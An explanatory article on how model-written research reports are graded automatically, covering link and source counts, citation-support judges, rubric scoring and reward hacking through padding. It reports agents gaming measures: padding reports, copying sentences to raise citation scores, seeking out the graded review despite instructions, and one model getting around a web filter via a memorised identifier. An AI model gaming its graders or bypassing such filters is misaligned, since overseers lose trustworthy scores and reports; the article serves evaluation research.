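# Automated grading of model-written research reports, and how models exploit countable criteria

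## What is being graded, and the three kinds of automated check

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen team all offer one, usually under the name "deep research". Each is built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. The developer gives the model a search engine and a way to open web pages. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal version with three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets. The model opens the pages that look useful, adds their text to a pool of evidence, and repeats the process until it chooses to stop. It then writes the report from the question and the pool. According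 to *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the commercial products also ask the user to clarify a vague request before they start searching.

The report is prose under headings, often with tables, and with links or a reference list. The useful unit for grading is the claim, a single factual statement that a reader can check on its own. Fan and colleagues put 100 queries to each of four products and measured the reports in tokens and in claim–source pairs. A token is a word or piece of a word, and 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 English words. A claim–source pair is a claim together with one source cited for it.

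| Product | Average length (tokens) | Average claim–source pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 109 |
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 25 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 78 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 117 |

These are 2025 products, so the exact numbers will have changed, but they show that a longer report doesn't always have more citations. Qwen's reports had about 50% more pairs than Gemini's, in about 60% of the length. Some reports are much longer than any of these averages. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens.

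### Why experts cannot grade at scale

Reading alone takes a long time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five experts to rank reports on computer-science questions, three reports at a time. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes when the experts also judged relevance, completeness and citations. Even then, they checked only five to eight claims per report. At an assumed three minutes a pair, one person would need more than five hours to check all 109 pairs in an average OpenAI report.

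The person also has to know the subject. Fan and colleagues sorted over 150,000 real queries to Qwen's product and found that 37% concerned science and technology and another 17% economics and business. Specialists in such fields are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. Less specialised labelling also takes many hours. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues needed about 500 person-hours to get 2,458 dependable yes-or-no verdicts on whether a research report or a coding transcript met a stated requirement. Two groups labelled every item and the researchers settled the disagreements, so each verdict took about 12 minutes of work on average.

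*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 16 research agents against 44,102 criteria, which took roughly 700,000 verdicts. At 12 minutes each, people would need about 140,000 hours. That estimate is too high, because someone who has read a report once can answer many questions about it, and because the 12-minute figure comes from Peng and colleagues' coding transcripts, which were far longer than these reports. Even a tenth of the estimate would be seven years of full-time work for one person.

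The grader also has no answer key to check a report against. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two sorts of task. In one, the agent must find how many titled players' accounts chess.com reported closing in 2024. That number is fixed, so a program can compare the agent's answer with a stored one. In the other, the agent must write a report for undergraduates on the evolution of artistic styles up to the present day. Two good reports on that subject might share few facts, and the right content changes with the date. Experts often disagree too. In Hwang and colleagues' study, two experts comparing the same pair of reports reached the same verdict only 55% of the time. That figure rises to 83% under a more forgiving treatment of ties, so much of the disagreement was probably over whether either report was better at all. Still, it makes expert judgment an imprecise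 target for software to imitate.

### Three kinds of automated check

A countable check is a test that a script can run without analyzing what the text means. It counts sources, links, headings or words, or confirms that a reference list exists and that its links open. Such checks take almost no compute, give the same result every time, and catch faults such as an empty section or a dead link. Peng and colleagues note that rubric-style grading of language models began with similar simple rules about formatting and keywords, and that researchers found them inadequate as the outputs grew longer. A script that counts 30 links returns 30 whether or not any of the linked pages is relevant to the sentence that cites it.

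A citation-support check tests that relation by splitting the report into claims, fetching the page cited for each, and asking a language model whether the page supports the claim. This produces two percentages. Citation accuracy is the share of the report's citations whose source supports the claim they are attached to. Citation coverage is the share of the report's claims that carry a supporting citation. (Hwang and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "citation precision" and "citation recall" for closely related measures.) A report with 100 claims and only one citation, which supports its claim, has an accuracy of 100% and a coverage of 1%. A system can also have lower accuracy but more supporting citations. Sharma and colleagues found that Gemini's agent produced 111 citations at 81% accuracy, or about 90 supporting citations, while Perplexity's produced 31 at 90%, or about 28.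 None of these measures shows whether the claims answered the question. As Huang and colleagues point out, a factuality check can identify an unsupported statement but cannot penalise a missing one.

Rubric judging is meant to grade the content itself. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a judge is a language model that reads the report and decides which criteria it meets. In the simplest version, the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. A typical criterion in Wang and colleagues' benchmark is that a report on the American market for AI services gives the market's size for 2024 and 2025. This is a presence criterion, which a report meets by containing something. A report meets an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a factual error or a digression. Absence criteria are important because Hwang and colleagues observed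 that research agents go wrong more often by straying off topic than by making things up. A judge can also work without a list of criteria, and it can score one report alone (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging).

### What the scores are for

The most visible use of scores is ranking products. In Huang and colleagues' table, Claude Opus 5 ranks first, with 57% of the knowledge that their criteria call for. Developers also use scores to filter outputs, keeping only the reports that pass. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write example research sessions and kept those in the required format; for questions with a short known answer, they also required the right answer. They used the roughly 16,000 sessions that passed to give their own agent its initial training.

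They then used scores in a more demanding way, as the reward in reinforcement learning. For each question, the training software has the model write several answers, and a judge or a script scores each one. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that answers like the higher-scoring ones become slightly more likely and answers like the lower-scoring ones slightly less. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a single training run that went through more than 12,000 medical questions five times. No panel of experts could supply scores at that rate. Quality affects training only through the score, so if a careful paragraph and a bluffing one earn the same reward, training does not favor the careful one.

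This is why training puts more pressure on a measure than the other uses do. Suppose a judge scores long reports slightly too high. In a ranking, the flaw moves some products up a place or two. In a filter, it lets through too many long reports, but only from those the model would have written anyway. In training, each round makes the model's next reports a little longer, the judge scores those too, and the error compounds over thousands of rounds. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a company that keeps revising its product to climb a leaderboard is doing something similar by hand, and more slowly.

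Reward hacking occurs when the measured score rises while the thing it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the true objective to decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a more practical one, in which a model learns to cater to the preferences of the judge that trains it. Researchers detect this by having a stronger judge grade the same answers and looking for a gap between the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two causes. A judge may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters. Shao and colleagues give an example that involves no misjudgment, in which an agent raises its citation precision by copying sentences word for word from its sources. The sources do support the claims, but the report becomes a collection of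 excerpts.

Padding is the form of hacking that countable criteria encourage. It is material that adds length, claims or citations without helping to answer the question. A long report is not necessarily padded, since a question with many parts needs a long answer. Some padding is repetition. Fan and colleagues describe agents that rely on a few sources and repeat them from section to section in slightly different words. Unsupported content is a worse kind of padding. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, examined about 1,000 reports and placed over 39% of the failures in the writing stage, where the problems included professional-looking content with no support. Padding can also consist of true, properly sourced statements that are irrelevant to the question, and these will all pass a citation-support check.

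### Three invented reports

The three reports below are invented, because real reports differ in too many ways at once to show what a given score depends on. All three answer the same question, for example whether a heat pump costs less to run than a gas boiler in a cold climate, and are graded with the same rubric of ten equally weighted presence criteria.

Report A has 1,500 words and 12 distinct sources. It makes 20 claims, each with one citation, and the cited sources support 18 of them. It meets six of the ten criteria, so it is decent but has gaps.

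Report B is A plus another 1,500 words. The new text makes 20 more claims, again with one citation each, but the cited pages support only 10 of them. The list of sources grows to 30. The new text mentions the topics that A left out but doesn't fully cover them. For example, the rubric requires a comparison of maintenance costs, and B says only that they "vary considerably". A lenient judge accepts two such passages and credits B with eight criteria, while a strict judge still credits it with six.

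Report C also adds 1,500 words, 20 claims and a list of 30 sources to A. Every added claim in C is true and its source supports it, but the claims are irrelevant. They cover the history of refrigeration and the founding dates of boiler manufacturers. Like A, C meets six criteria.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Distinct sources | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| Claims (one citation each) | 20 | 40 | 40 |
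| Claims that the cited source supports | 18 | 28 | 38 |
| Criteria met, out of 10 | 6 | 8 (lenient judge) or 6 (strict judge) | 6 |

A reader who wants the question answered should prefer A. B and C both take twice as long to read. C leaves the reader no better informed about heating bills, and 12 of B's 40 claims lack support, with no indication of which ones.

Suppose the same model wrote answers A and B during training, and the lenient judge supplies the reward. B scores 0.8 and A scores 0.6, so the update makes writing like B's more likely. With the strict judge, both score 0.6 and the update favours neither. This is better, but it still doesn't train the model to write A rather than B. It doesn't favour A over C either, because the two tie on this rubric even though no judge has misread C. A good scoring method should rank A first, as the reader would.

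## Counting sources, links, headings and words

Many research agents write their reports in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks structure with symbols. A hash sign at the start of a line makes it a heading, and a link is a phrase in square brackets followed by an address in parentheses. Because these symbols are regular, a script can easily find every heading and link. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC describe in detail such a script, which they used to extract the citations from reports by 14 language models.

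### From a Markdown file to a set of counts

The script first standardises spacing and line endings and deletes blocks of code, because brackets in code can look like citations. It then builds a syntax tree, which records which parts of the file are headings, paragraphs and links, and how they are nested. From the tree, it collects citations in each form that the models use: a link in a sentence, a bare web address, a footnote, or a bracketed number that points to a list at the end. It counts a range such as 1–3 as three citations.

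Next, the script removes duplicates. Report A has 20 citations but only 12 distinct sources, and a script that skipped this step would count 20. Onweller and colleagues' script puts each address into a standard form before comparing, so that a trivial difference in how the model typed it doesn't turn one page into two. The script still counts the same material twice when it appears at different addresses, such as a preprint and the journal version of the same paper, or two news sites that carry the same press release.

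The script also needs a rule for which sentences a citation covers. If a single citation ends a passage, Onweller and colleagues credit it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. This is reasonable for a paragraph that summarises one source, but it also credits that source for any sentence the model made up. Human annotators have the same difficulty, and the guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tell them to look for a sentence's citation in the sentence itself, in earlier sentences and in the list at the end of the report. Two scripts can therefore produce different counts of cited sentences for the same report, even if they count the same number of distinct links.

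The script tests the links by requesting each distinct address. A link scores 1 if readable content comes back and 0 if the request fails, whether because the page doesn't exist, the server takes too long or the site blocks automated visitors. A real article behind a paywall can therefore score 0, while an invented address will score 1 if the site answers every bad address with its home page.

Twelve of the 14 models scored above 94% on this test of whether links work, and GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159. Scores this high make the better models hard to rank. They are also a poor guide to whether the linked pages support the text. When Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, its share of working links fell only from 100% to 99%, but the share of citations whose page supported the stated facts, as judged by a language model,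 fell from 79% to 17%.

Headings and words are simpler to count, but someone still has to choose the rules. Suppose the instructions require a section called "Running costs". A script that looks for exactly those words rejects "What it costs to run". Accepting any heading that contains "cost" fixes this, but it also lets through a heading with nothing under it unless the script counts the words before the next heading. For the length of the whole report, the main choice is whether to include the reference list. Thirty entries of 15 words each would add 450 words to B or C, nearly a third of the length of A.

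### Thresholds and proportional scores

A grader needs a rule to turn a count into a score. Under a proportional rule, a report earns a fixed amount for every source, so 30 sources earn two and a half times as much as 12. Under a threshold rule, a report passes only if it reaches a minimum. Here are the three invented reports scored under several rules of each kind.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
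| One point per distinct source | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| One point per 100 words | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Distinct sources per 1,000 words | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| At least 10 distinct sources | pass | pass | pass |
| At least 20 distinct sources | fail | pass | pass |
| At most 2,000 words | pass | fail | fail |

None of the rules separates B from C, although all of C's added claims are supported and only half of B's are. Dividing the number of sources by length still ranks A last, because B and C added sources slightly faster than they added words. Only the word limit puts A first, but it would do that for any short report, even a bad one, and it would fail a good answer to a question that needed 3,000 words.

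The rules differ most in training. With a proportional rule, the 31st source raises the score as much as the first, and so does the 300th, so the model always gains by adding another. With a minimum of 10, sources after the tenth add nothing to the score. However, the model still gains by adding sources until it reaches the minimum. If the minimum is 20, a model that would have written report A can raise its score by adding any eight links, relevant or not. To avoid this, a developer has to set the minimum low enough that decent reports meet it without padding, and then the rule can identify only the worst reports.

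A capped score is the number of sources divided by a target, up to a maximum of 1. With a target of 10, a report with four sources scores 0.4, one with seven scores 0.7, and A, B and C all score 1. Unlike a plain pass or fail, this gives a model partial credit as it improves from a very low base, but sources beyond the target still don't raise the score.

### Comparing the references with an expert's

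All of these rules treat every source as equally good. A grader of literature reviews can be more selective. Experts have already written reviews on many subjects and listed the works they consider relevant, so the grader can check how much the agent's list overlaps with theirs.

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) grades an agent's report by comparing its references with those of a peer-reviewed survey paper, which is a long review of a research area. For each of 100 surveys, a language model wrote a request to which the survey would be the ideal answer, and the agent responds to that request with its own report. Precision is the share of the agent's references that also appear in the survey, and recall is the share of the survey's references that the agent found. The grading relies partly on a language model's judgment, because a model has to decide whether each linked page is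 a scholarly article and extract its title before the titles can be matched.

Their results show that a raw citation count can mislead. OpenAI's agent cited about 10 works per report with a precision of 38.5%, or roughly four matches. Google's Gemini agent cited about 32 with a precision of 14.5%, or roughly five matches. Gemini's more than 20 extra references produced about one extra match, but a score proportional to the number of references would have been about three times as high for Gemini.

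Recall was tiny for both, at 3.3% and 3.6%, largely because the surveys cite 153 works on average. *Lacuna* (2026) reports the same mismatch on a set of 25 machine-learning surveys, where the experts cited about 140 papers and the agents between 6 and 16. Even if all 16 of an agent's papers were in the experts' list, recall would be only 11%. An agent can hardly raise its recall without citing far more papers, so scoring on recall creates a poor incentive if the user wanted a short report.

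*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests agents by giving them a paper's abstract and having them write its related-work section, the part that discusses earlier studies. The human-written sections cite 23 works on average, and a language model marks which of those a good section could not omit or replace. Reference coverage is the share of the marked works that the agent cites. An agent with 20 references could add another 500 without lowering its coverage, and might raise it, so this measure alone does not prevent padding.

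Patel and colleagues therefore use two other measures alongside it. For the relevance rate, a judge scores every source 0, 1 or 2, and the grader averages the scores and divides by two, so an irrelevant source lowers the rate. Document importance is the median citation count of the agent's sources divided by that of the human's sources, capped at 1. Adding two or three famous papers to a long list barely changes the median.

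OpenAI's agent had a relevance rate of 0.629, slightly higher than the 0.585 of the human-written sections, but its coverage was only 0.187. It was good at finding papers on the subject but not the important ones. That conclusion depends on the language model marking references correctly, and the evidence for that is weaker. The model agreed with computer-science PhD students 65.9% of the time on whether a reference was important, and most of the disagreements were over works that the students thought important and the model did not. Patel and colleagues also describe the expert's list as only one reasonable set of references among many, so an agent that found a different but equally good set would score badly.

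The effect on the invented reports depends on which extra sources they cite. Suppose an expert review of heating costs cites 50 works, five of which are among A's 12 sources. A's precision is then 42% and its recall 10%. C has the same five matches among 30 sources, since no review of heating costs would cite a history of refrigeration, so its precision drops to 17%. F1, a common way of combining precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum. It gives A 0.16 and C 0.13, which is the right order and better than every proportional rule in the table. But B's extra sources are on relevant topics. If three of them are in the review, B has eight matches and an F1 of 0.20, ahead of A. Overlap depends only on which works a report cites, so B would score the same if it misstated what those works found.

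### Agents that find the published review

Another weakness of grading against a published review is that the review is usually on the web, so an agent can find it, copy its reference list and score nearly perfectly without doing any research. Li and colleagues put a cut-off date in each request partly to prevent this. Some models ignored the date and retrieved the review anyway, so Li and colleagues added an instruction not to cite it. An agent can follow that instruction and still copy the review's references.

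*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark of more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews, which collect and weigh the studies on a medical question. It compares the agent's conclusion with the reviewers' conclusion instead of comparing reference lists. A language model splits both conclusions into single facts. Precision reflects how many of the agent's facts the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent included. In a blog post about the project, Jung writes that the logs showed agents looking for the original Cochrane articles, although the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) prohibited this.

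The researchers then stopped relying on instructions and put a filter between the agents and the web. It removes pages from Cochrane's site, pages that mention Cochrane or the review's title, and search results published after the review. Every system scored lower with the filter on, by 0.020 to 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main comparison, OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest both with and without the filter, but its score fell from 0.508 to 0.337 when the filter was on. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the filter on.

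Losing access to the answer probably explains most of the fall, though maybe not all. In a manual check of 150 tool outputs, about 7% of what the filter had blocked was harmless, so the agents also lost some legitimate evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also got around the filter. It had memorised one review's permanent identifier and used it to request the article from a medical database, until Jung and colleagues blocked this method.

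A research agent helping a patient should find the Cochrane review. But when it does, the score reflects its ability to locate one document, while the benchmark is meant to measure how well it weighs many. If a developer used overlap with published surveys as the reward, the model could earn it most easily by learning to search for the survey.

### Sixty years of automated essay scoring

Educators faced the problem of countable proxies long before research agents existed. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Les Perelman, a critic of essay-scoring software at MIT, dates automated essay scoring to 1966, when Ellis Page introduced Project Essay Grade. Such software uses proxies, which are countable features that tend to accompany good writing. Long words, for instance, might serve as a proxy for a wide vocabulary. Page found that his program's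 scores were hard to distinguish from a human rater's. He also asked in 1966 whether a shrewd student could earn a good grade by putting in the proxies.

Agreement with human raters doesn't resolve that objection, because a proxy can track quality closely among students who are just trying to write a good essay and stop tracking it once students write for the proxy. Advocates of the software first defended it by citing this agreement. Perelman, citing the researchers Attali and Burstein, argues that this defense was not enough.

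The Educational Testing Service (ETS) began using a program called e-rater in 1999 to help score essays by business-school applicants. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), an ETS study co-written by one of the program's developers, concluded that e-rater might fail to evaluate essays accurately if it were the only grader in a high-stakes test. Writers can exploit such programs by repeating the same paragraph, swapping plain words for fancier ones, reusing the wording of the question, or adding stock phrases that introduce an argument without making one. B's statement that maintenance costs "vary considerably" is similar to the last of these.

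*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes Perelman's BABEL Generator, a program that writes incoherent essays full of the features that scoring programs use as proxies for quality. Perelman reports that several scoring programs gave these essays high scores.

The defenders also had a practical reply. If the weakness is using software as the sole grader, the test can keep a human rater and have the software flag suspicious essays for that person to examine. ETS moved in this direction. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in a short summary with the same title as the original study, report that the research led to flags in later versions of e-rater. In 2018, as Perelman acknowledges, ETS researchers described a further check that identifies essays from the BABEL Generator.

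These changes added detectors but kept the proxies. ETS still says automated scoring systems often rely on features such as grammar, mechanics, style and organization. A detector built for the BABEL Generator's essays may well miss those from a different generator. Human review has limits too, since raters tend to give a memorised template the benefit of the doubt until they have seen it several times.

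Herrington and Moran argue that machine scoring may teach students that surface features matter more than content, according to an annotated bibliography from NCTE, the American association of English teachers. The worry is stronger for a language model in training, because it is scored on each of thousands of attempts, while a student sits the exam only a few times.

### A report that a count would pass

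In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and "agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It had 45 endnotes, enough to meet any reasonable minimum number of sources. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the 45 accurately cited a real source. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had altered titles or other false details, and the remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

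GPTZero also compared many of the sources with the passages that cite them, and judged that only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its passage. In another case, the report describes AI agents at a Japanese railway company, but the source appears to be a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, so it benefits from findings like these. It also says that its citation checker has a relatively high rate of false alarms, because it flags anything it can't verify online. Many of the 28 altered citations paraphrase the source's title, but a patient reader can still find the right page, so calling them fabrications would be too strong. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the Financial Times also verified the errors, and the organisations named in the false case studies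 disputed the claims. Going Concern, an accounting news site, says the KPMG report has since been removed. GPTZero suspects that an AI tool produced the citations, because the mistakes are consistent and typical of language models.

A link test would not have helped, because the endnotes contain no web addresses. A script that divides working links by total links would be dividing zero by zero, and whether the report then passes depends on how the programmer handled that case. It is better to search for each work by title and author. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero's tool does this, using the open web and academic databases. Searching takes more effort than opening a link, and it still shows only that the source exists.

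### What counts catch

Counts are still worth running because they can detect some crude failures. Li and colleagues found a report in which Gemini 2.5 Pro supported a claim about counting bus passengers with a plausible but nonexistent ResearchGate address. A link test can detect that in seconds. Onweller and colleagues found that Pixtral Large, one of the weaker models, produced valid citations for only 17% of the queries. All the links it did provide worked, so a link test alone would have found no problem, but counting citations reveals how often they were missing. A script can also find a bracketed number with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites.

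These checks work best as a low threshold at the start of grading. A developer can run them on every report and pay for a language model to grade only those that pass, since there is no point in checking whether a dead link supports a sentence. Reports A, B and C would all pass a minimum of 10 working sources, and choosing among them requires reading those sources.

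## Checking whether a cited source supports the claim

The score from a citation-support check depends on how the software extracts the claims, how much of each cited page it reads and how strict the judge is. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check, called FACT. The benchmark consists of 100 research tasks written by specialists, and FACT is one of its two evaluation methods. The other scores each report against a rubric.

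### From the report to a verdict

In FACT, a language model lists each factual statement in a report with the web address cited for it. If several statements cite the same address for the same fact, the model keeps only one. A separate tool downloads each page as plain text, and a language model judges whether the text supports the statement. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both the listing and the judging because it was almost as accurate as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost less.

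Other researchers extract and judge claims differently. *Nomad* (2026) extracts only statements that contain a specific fact, such as a quantity, a date, a named entity or an event, so a conclusion like "a heat pump is the better choice for most homes" may go unchecked. When a claim cites several pages, *Dr.Credit* (2026) has the judge assess them both individually and together. For example, if a report says that electricity costs three times as much as gas and cites one page for each price, the pages support the comparison only when read together.

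The judge often reads only part of a page. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a small model first summarises each page to save money. If the summary leaves out the sentence that supports the claim, the judge will reject a good citation.

The possible verdicts also differ. FACT allows only "support" and "not support". *Beyond Single-shot Writing* uses "supported", "contradicted" and "insufficient". Fan and colleagues score each claim–source pair from 0 to 2 and report the average score and the share of pairs with full support.

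### Accuracy, coverage and the number of supported citations

If s of a report's n citations support their claims, its citation accuracy is s/n. If k of its m claims have a supporting citation, its coverage is k/m. ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues published in 2023, was a forerunner of these measures. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes ALCE as using a fixed collection of documents instead of live web pages. Its scorer was a natural language inference model, which decides whether one text follows from another.

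Report A has one citation per claim, so its accuracy and coverage are both 18/20, or 90%. If A's agent removed the citations from the two unsupported claims but kept the claims, accuracy would rise to 18/18, or 100%, while coverage would stay at 90%. The reader would be slightly worse off, with no page to check for those two claims, so accuracy is a poor measure on its own.

FACT reports accuracy and, instead of coverage, the average number of supported citations per report, which Du and colleagues call effective citations. They compute accuracy for each report and average the results, so a report with two citations counts as much as one with 200, and a report with none scores 0. Here are the results for some of the 2025 products they tested.

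| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 |

Sharma and colleagues give what appear to be Du and colleagues' figures for Gemini and Perplexity, 111 and 31. Du and colleagues' definition already excludes unsupported citations from these counts, so multiplying them by accuracy to get 90 and 28 corrects for unsupported citations twice.

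The count does not test relevance, so Du and colleagues are too generous in describing it as a measure of how much "useful and relevant information" an agent finds.

### Claims without a citation

FACT ignores statements that have no citation. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 50 expert-level report tasks, is designed to check more of the text. Its software sorts claims into six types and checks three of them: claims with their own citation, and two kinds of uncited claim whose support appears elsewhere in the report. It does not check structural sentences, statements that nobody could verify, or claims with no identifiable support.

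A claim may depend on sources cited in earlier sentences, so a language model first identifies the sentences it depends on. The judge then checks the claim against the sources cited in those sentences, along with any the claim cites itself. For example, a report might cite one page for this year's electricity price and another for the gas price, then say two paragraphs later, without a citation, that the gap has narrowed. The model would link that sentence to the earlier two, and the judge would check it against both pages. Han and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for this work. The whole evaluation, including a rubric, cost roughly $0.50 to $1.00 per report.

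DEER's method works only if an uncited claim can inherit a citation from earlier in the report. If an agent invents a statistic that depends on nothing earlier, DEER has no page to compare it with. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the web for evidence even when the report cites none. This can catch the invented statistic, but it tests whether the claim is true rather than whether a cited source supports it. *CompareDR* (2026) lets its judge request at most one such search per rubric item, for a narrow factual check, and only if the answer could materially change the score.

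### Real sources that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a citation can fail. The reference may be wrong, for example because the work doesn't exist, or the work may exist but not contain what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model cited SimpleQA, a real set of test questions, and wrote that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the SimpleQA paper says that the answers should not change over time.

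The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test in which a range of models were asked 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding. Another model then asked follow-up questions, and the instructions required citations throughout. The article gives the error rates for the research questions.

| System | Reference errors | Content errors |
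|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 without search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of Claude's reference errors, but nearly 30% of its claims still had content errors. GPT-5.2 Thinking made content errors far more often than Claude, yet a grader that checked only whether the sources existed would have scored it slightly higher.

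Newer models still misdescribe real papers, at least on a narrow task. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, a set of papers related to various research questions. The systems sometimes claimed that a paper nearly matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. The sample is small, and the uncertainty range runs from 38% to 100%. Models can sometimes catch these errors in their own writing. When the systems checked their claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones.

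Some content errors are easy to miss because the cited page contains the right words or numbers. *Nomad* gives the example of a report that says revenue grew 15% when the source says the number of users did. Other errors are omissions. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) grades these on a scale from 1, for reasonable compression, to 5, for a claim whose main message needs replacing. Suppose a study finds that heat pumps cost less to run than gas boilers, except in poorly insulated homes. A report that says only that heat pumps cost less omits an important condition and would probably score 3. If most of the homes studied were poorly insulated, the claim should score at least 4. A judge limited to yes or no would have to accept or reject the claim outright in either case.

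A failed check also doesn't show where the error arose. In some research agents, one model plans, several others take notes on sources, and another writes the report. The annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compare each sentence of the report with the plan and the notes, which can show whether the writing model misread a correct note or copied a mistaken one.

### How often the judge is wrong

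Du and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with human annotators on 100 pairs of statements and pages. The model matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. If about a fifth of the pairs were unsupported, as in Gemini's own reports, the 92% is based on only about 20 verdicts. The test started from statements already paired with URLs, so it doesn't estimate how many claims the extraction step missed.

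For *HalluHard*, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the content. The *HalluHard* judge, which reads the full text of sources, agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, an earlier method that reads only the short snippets in search results. Reading the full text probably helps, although the difference is about seven claims.

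In a larger and harder test, Leung and colleagues started with overviews of 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, and altered about 60% of the cited claims in one or more of 19 ways. For example, they changed dates, swapped cause and effect, or replaced a link with one to a real page on the wrong subject. This produced 624 claim–citation pairs. For each pair, six language models judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts, which made 1,248 questions in all. A human reviewer then checked every answer and settled the 378 cases in which the models disagreed.

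The final labels marked 79% of the pages as relevant but only 18% as supporting the claim. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, so more than half of the unaltered claims must also have lacked support. Either the original overviews cited their sources poorly or the labels are strict, so the error rates in this study may not carry over to ordinary reports.

Leung and colleagues used these labels to test eight judges. On factual support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the best judge cannot be identified from this test. More expensive judges did not reliably score higher, even though the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

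Judges with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. GPT-5.4-mini, with an F1 of 0.67, rejected 18% of the supported citations, while GPT-OSS-120B, with an F1 of 0.65, rejected 47%. These rates and the F1 scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 71 of the 509 unsupported citations (14%), and GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 12 (2%).

On factual support, three of the eight judges (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) passed more citations than were labeled as good. On relevance, all eight were too strict, passing between 43% and 72% of the pages. Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main error on factual support is rejecting good citations. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected only about 21 good citations, so most of its mistakes on this benchmark came from accepting bad ones.

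The table below applies the error rates of three judges to the invented reports.

| Measured citation accuracy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, at the rates in Du and colleagues | 87% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, at the rates in Leung and colleagues | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, at the rates in Leung and colleagues | 48% | 38% | 50% |

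The order of the reports is the same in every row, but A's score ranges from 48% to 87% depending on the judge. Two citation accuracies are therefore comparable only if the same judge produced both. Leung and colleagues point out that, in training, a lenient judge rewards bad citations, while a strict one may teach a model to hedge or cite less.

The judges also do poorly on ambiguous cases, which their average scores don't show. On the 115 support questions that divided the six labelling models, each model matched the final answer only 43% to 67% of the time. The study is also weakened by taking all its pairs from a single document and by using two of the eight judges on the labelling panel. Those two, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest scores on relevance and support respectively. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap does not account for their findings on cost and quality.

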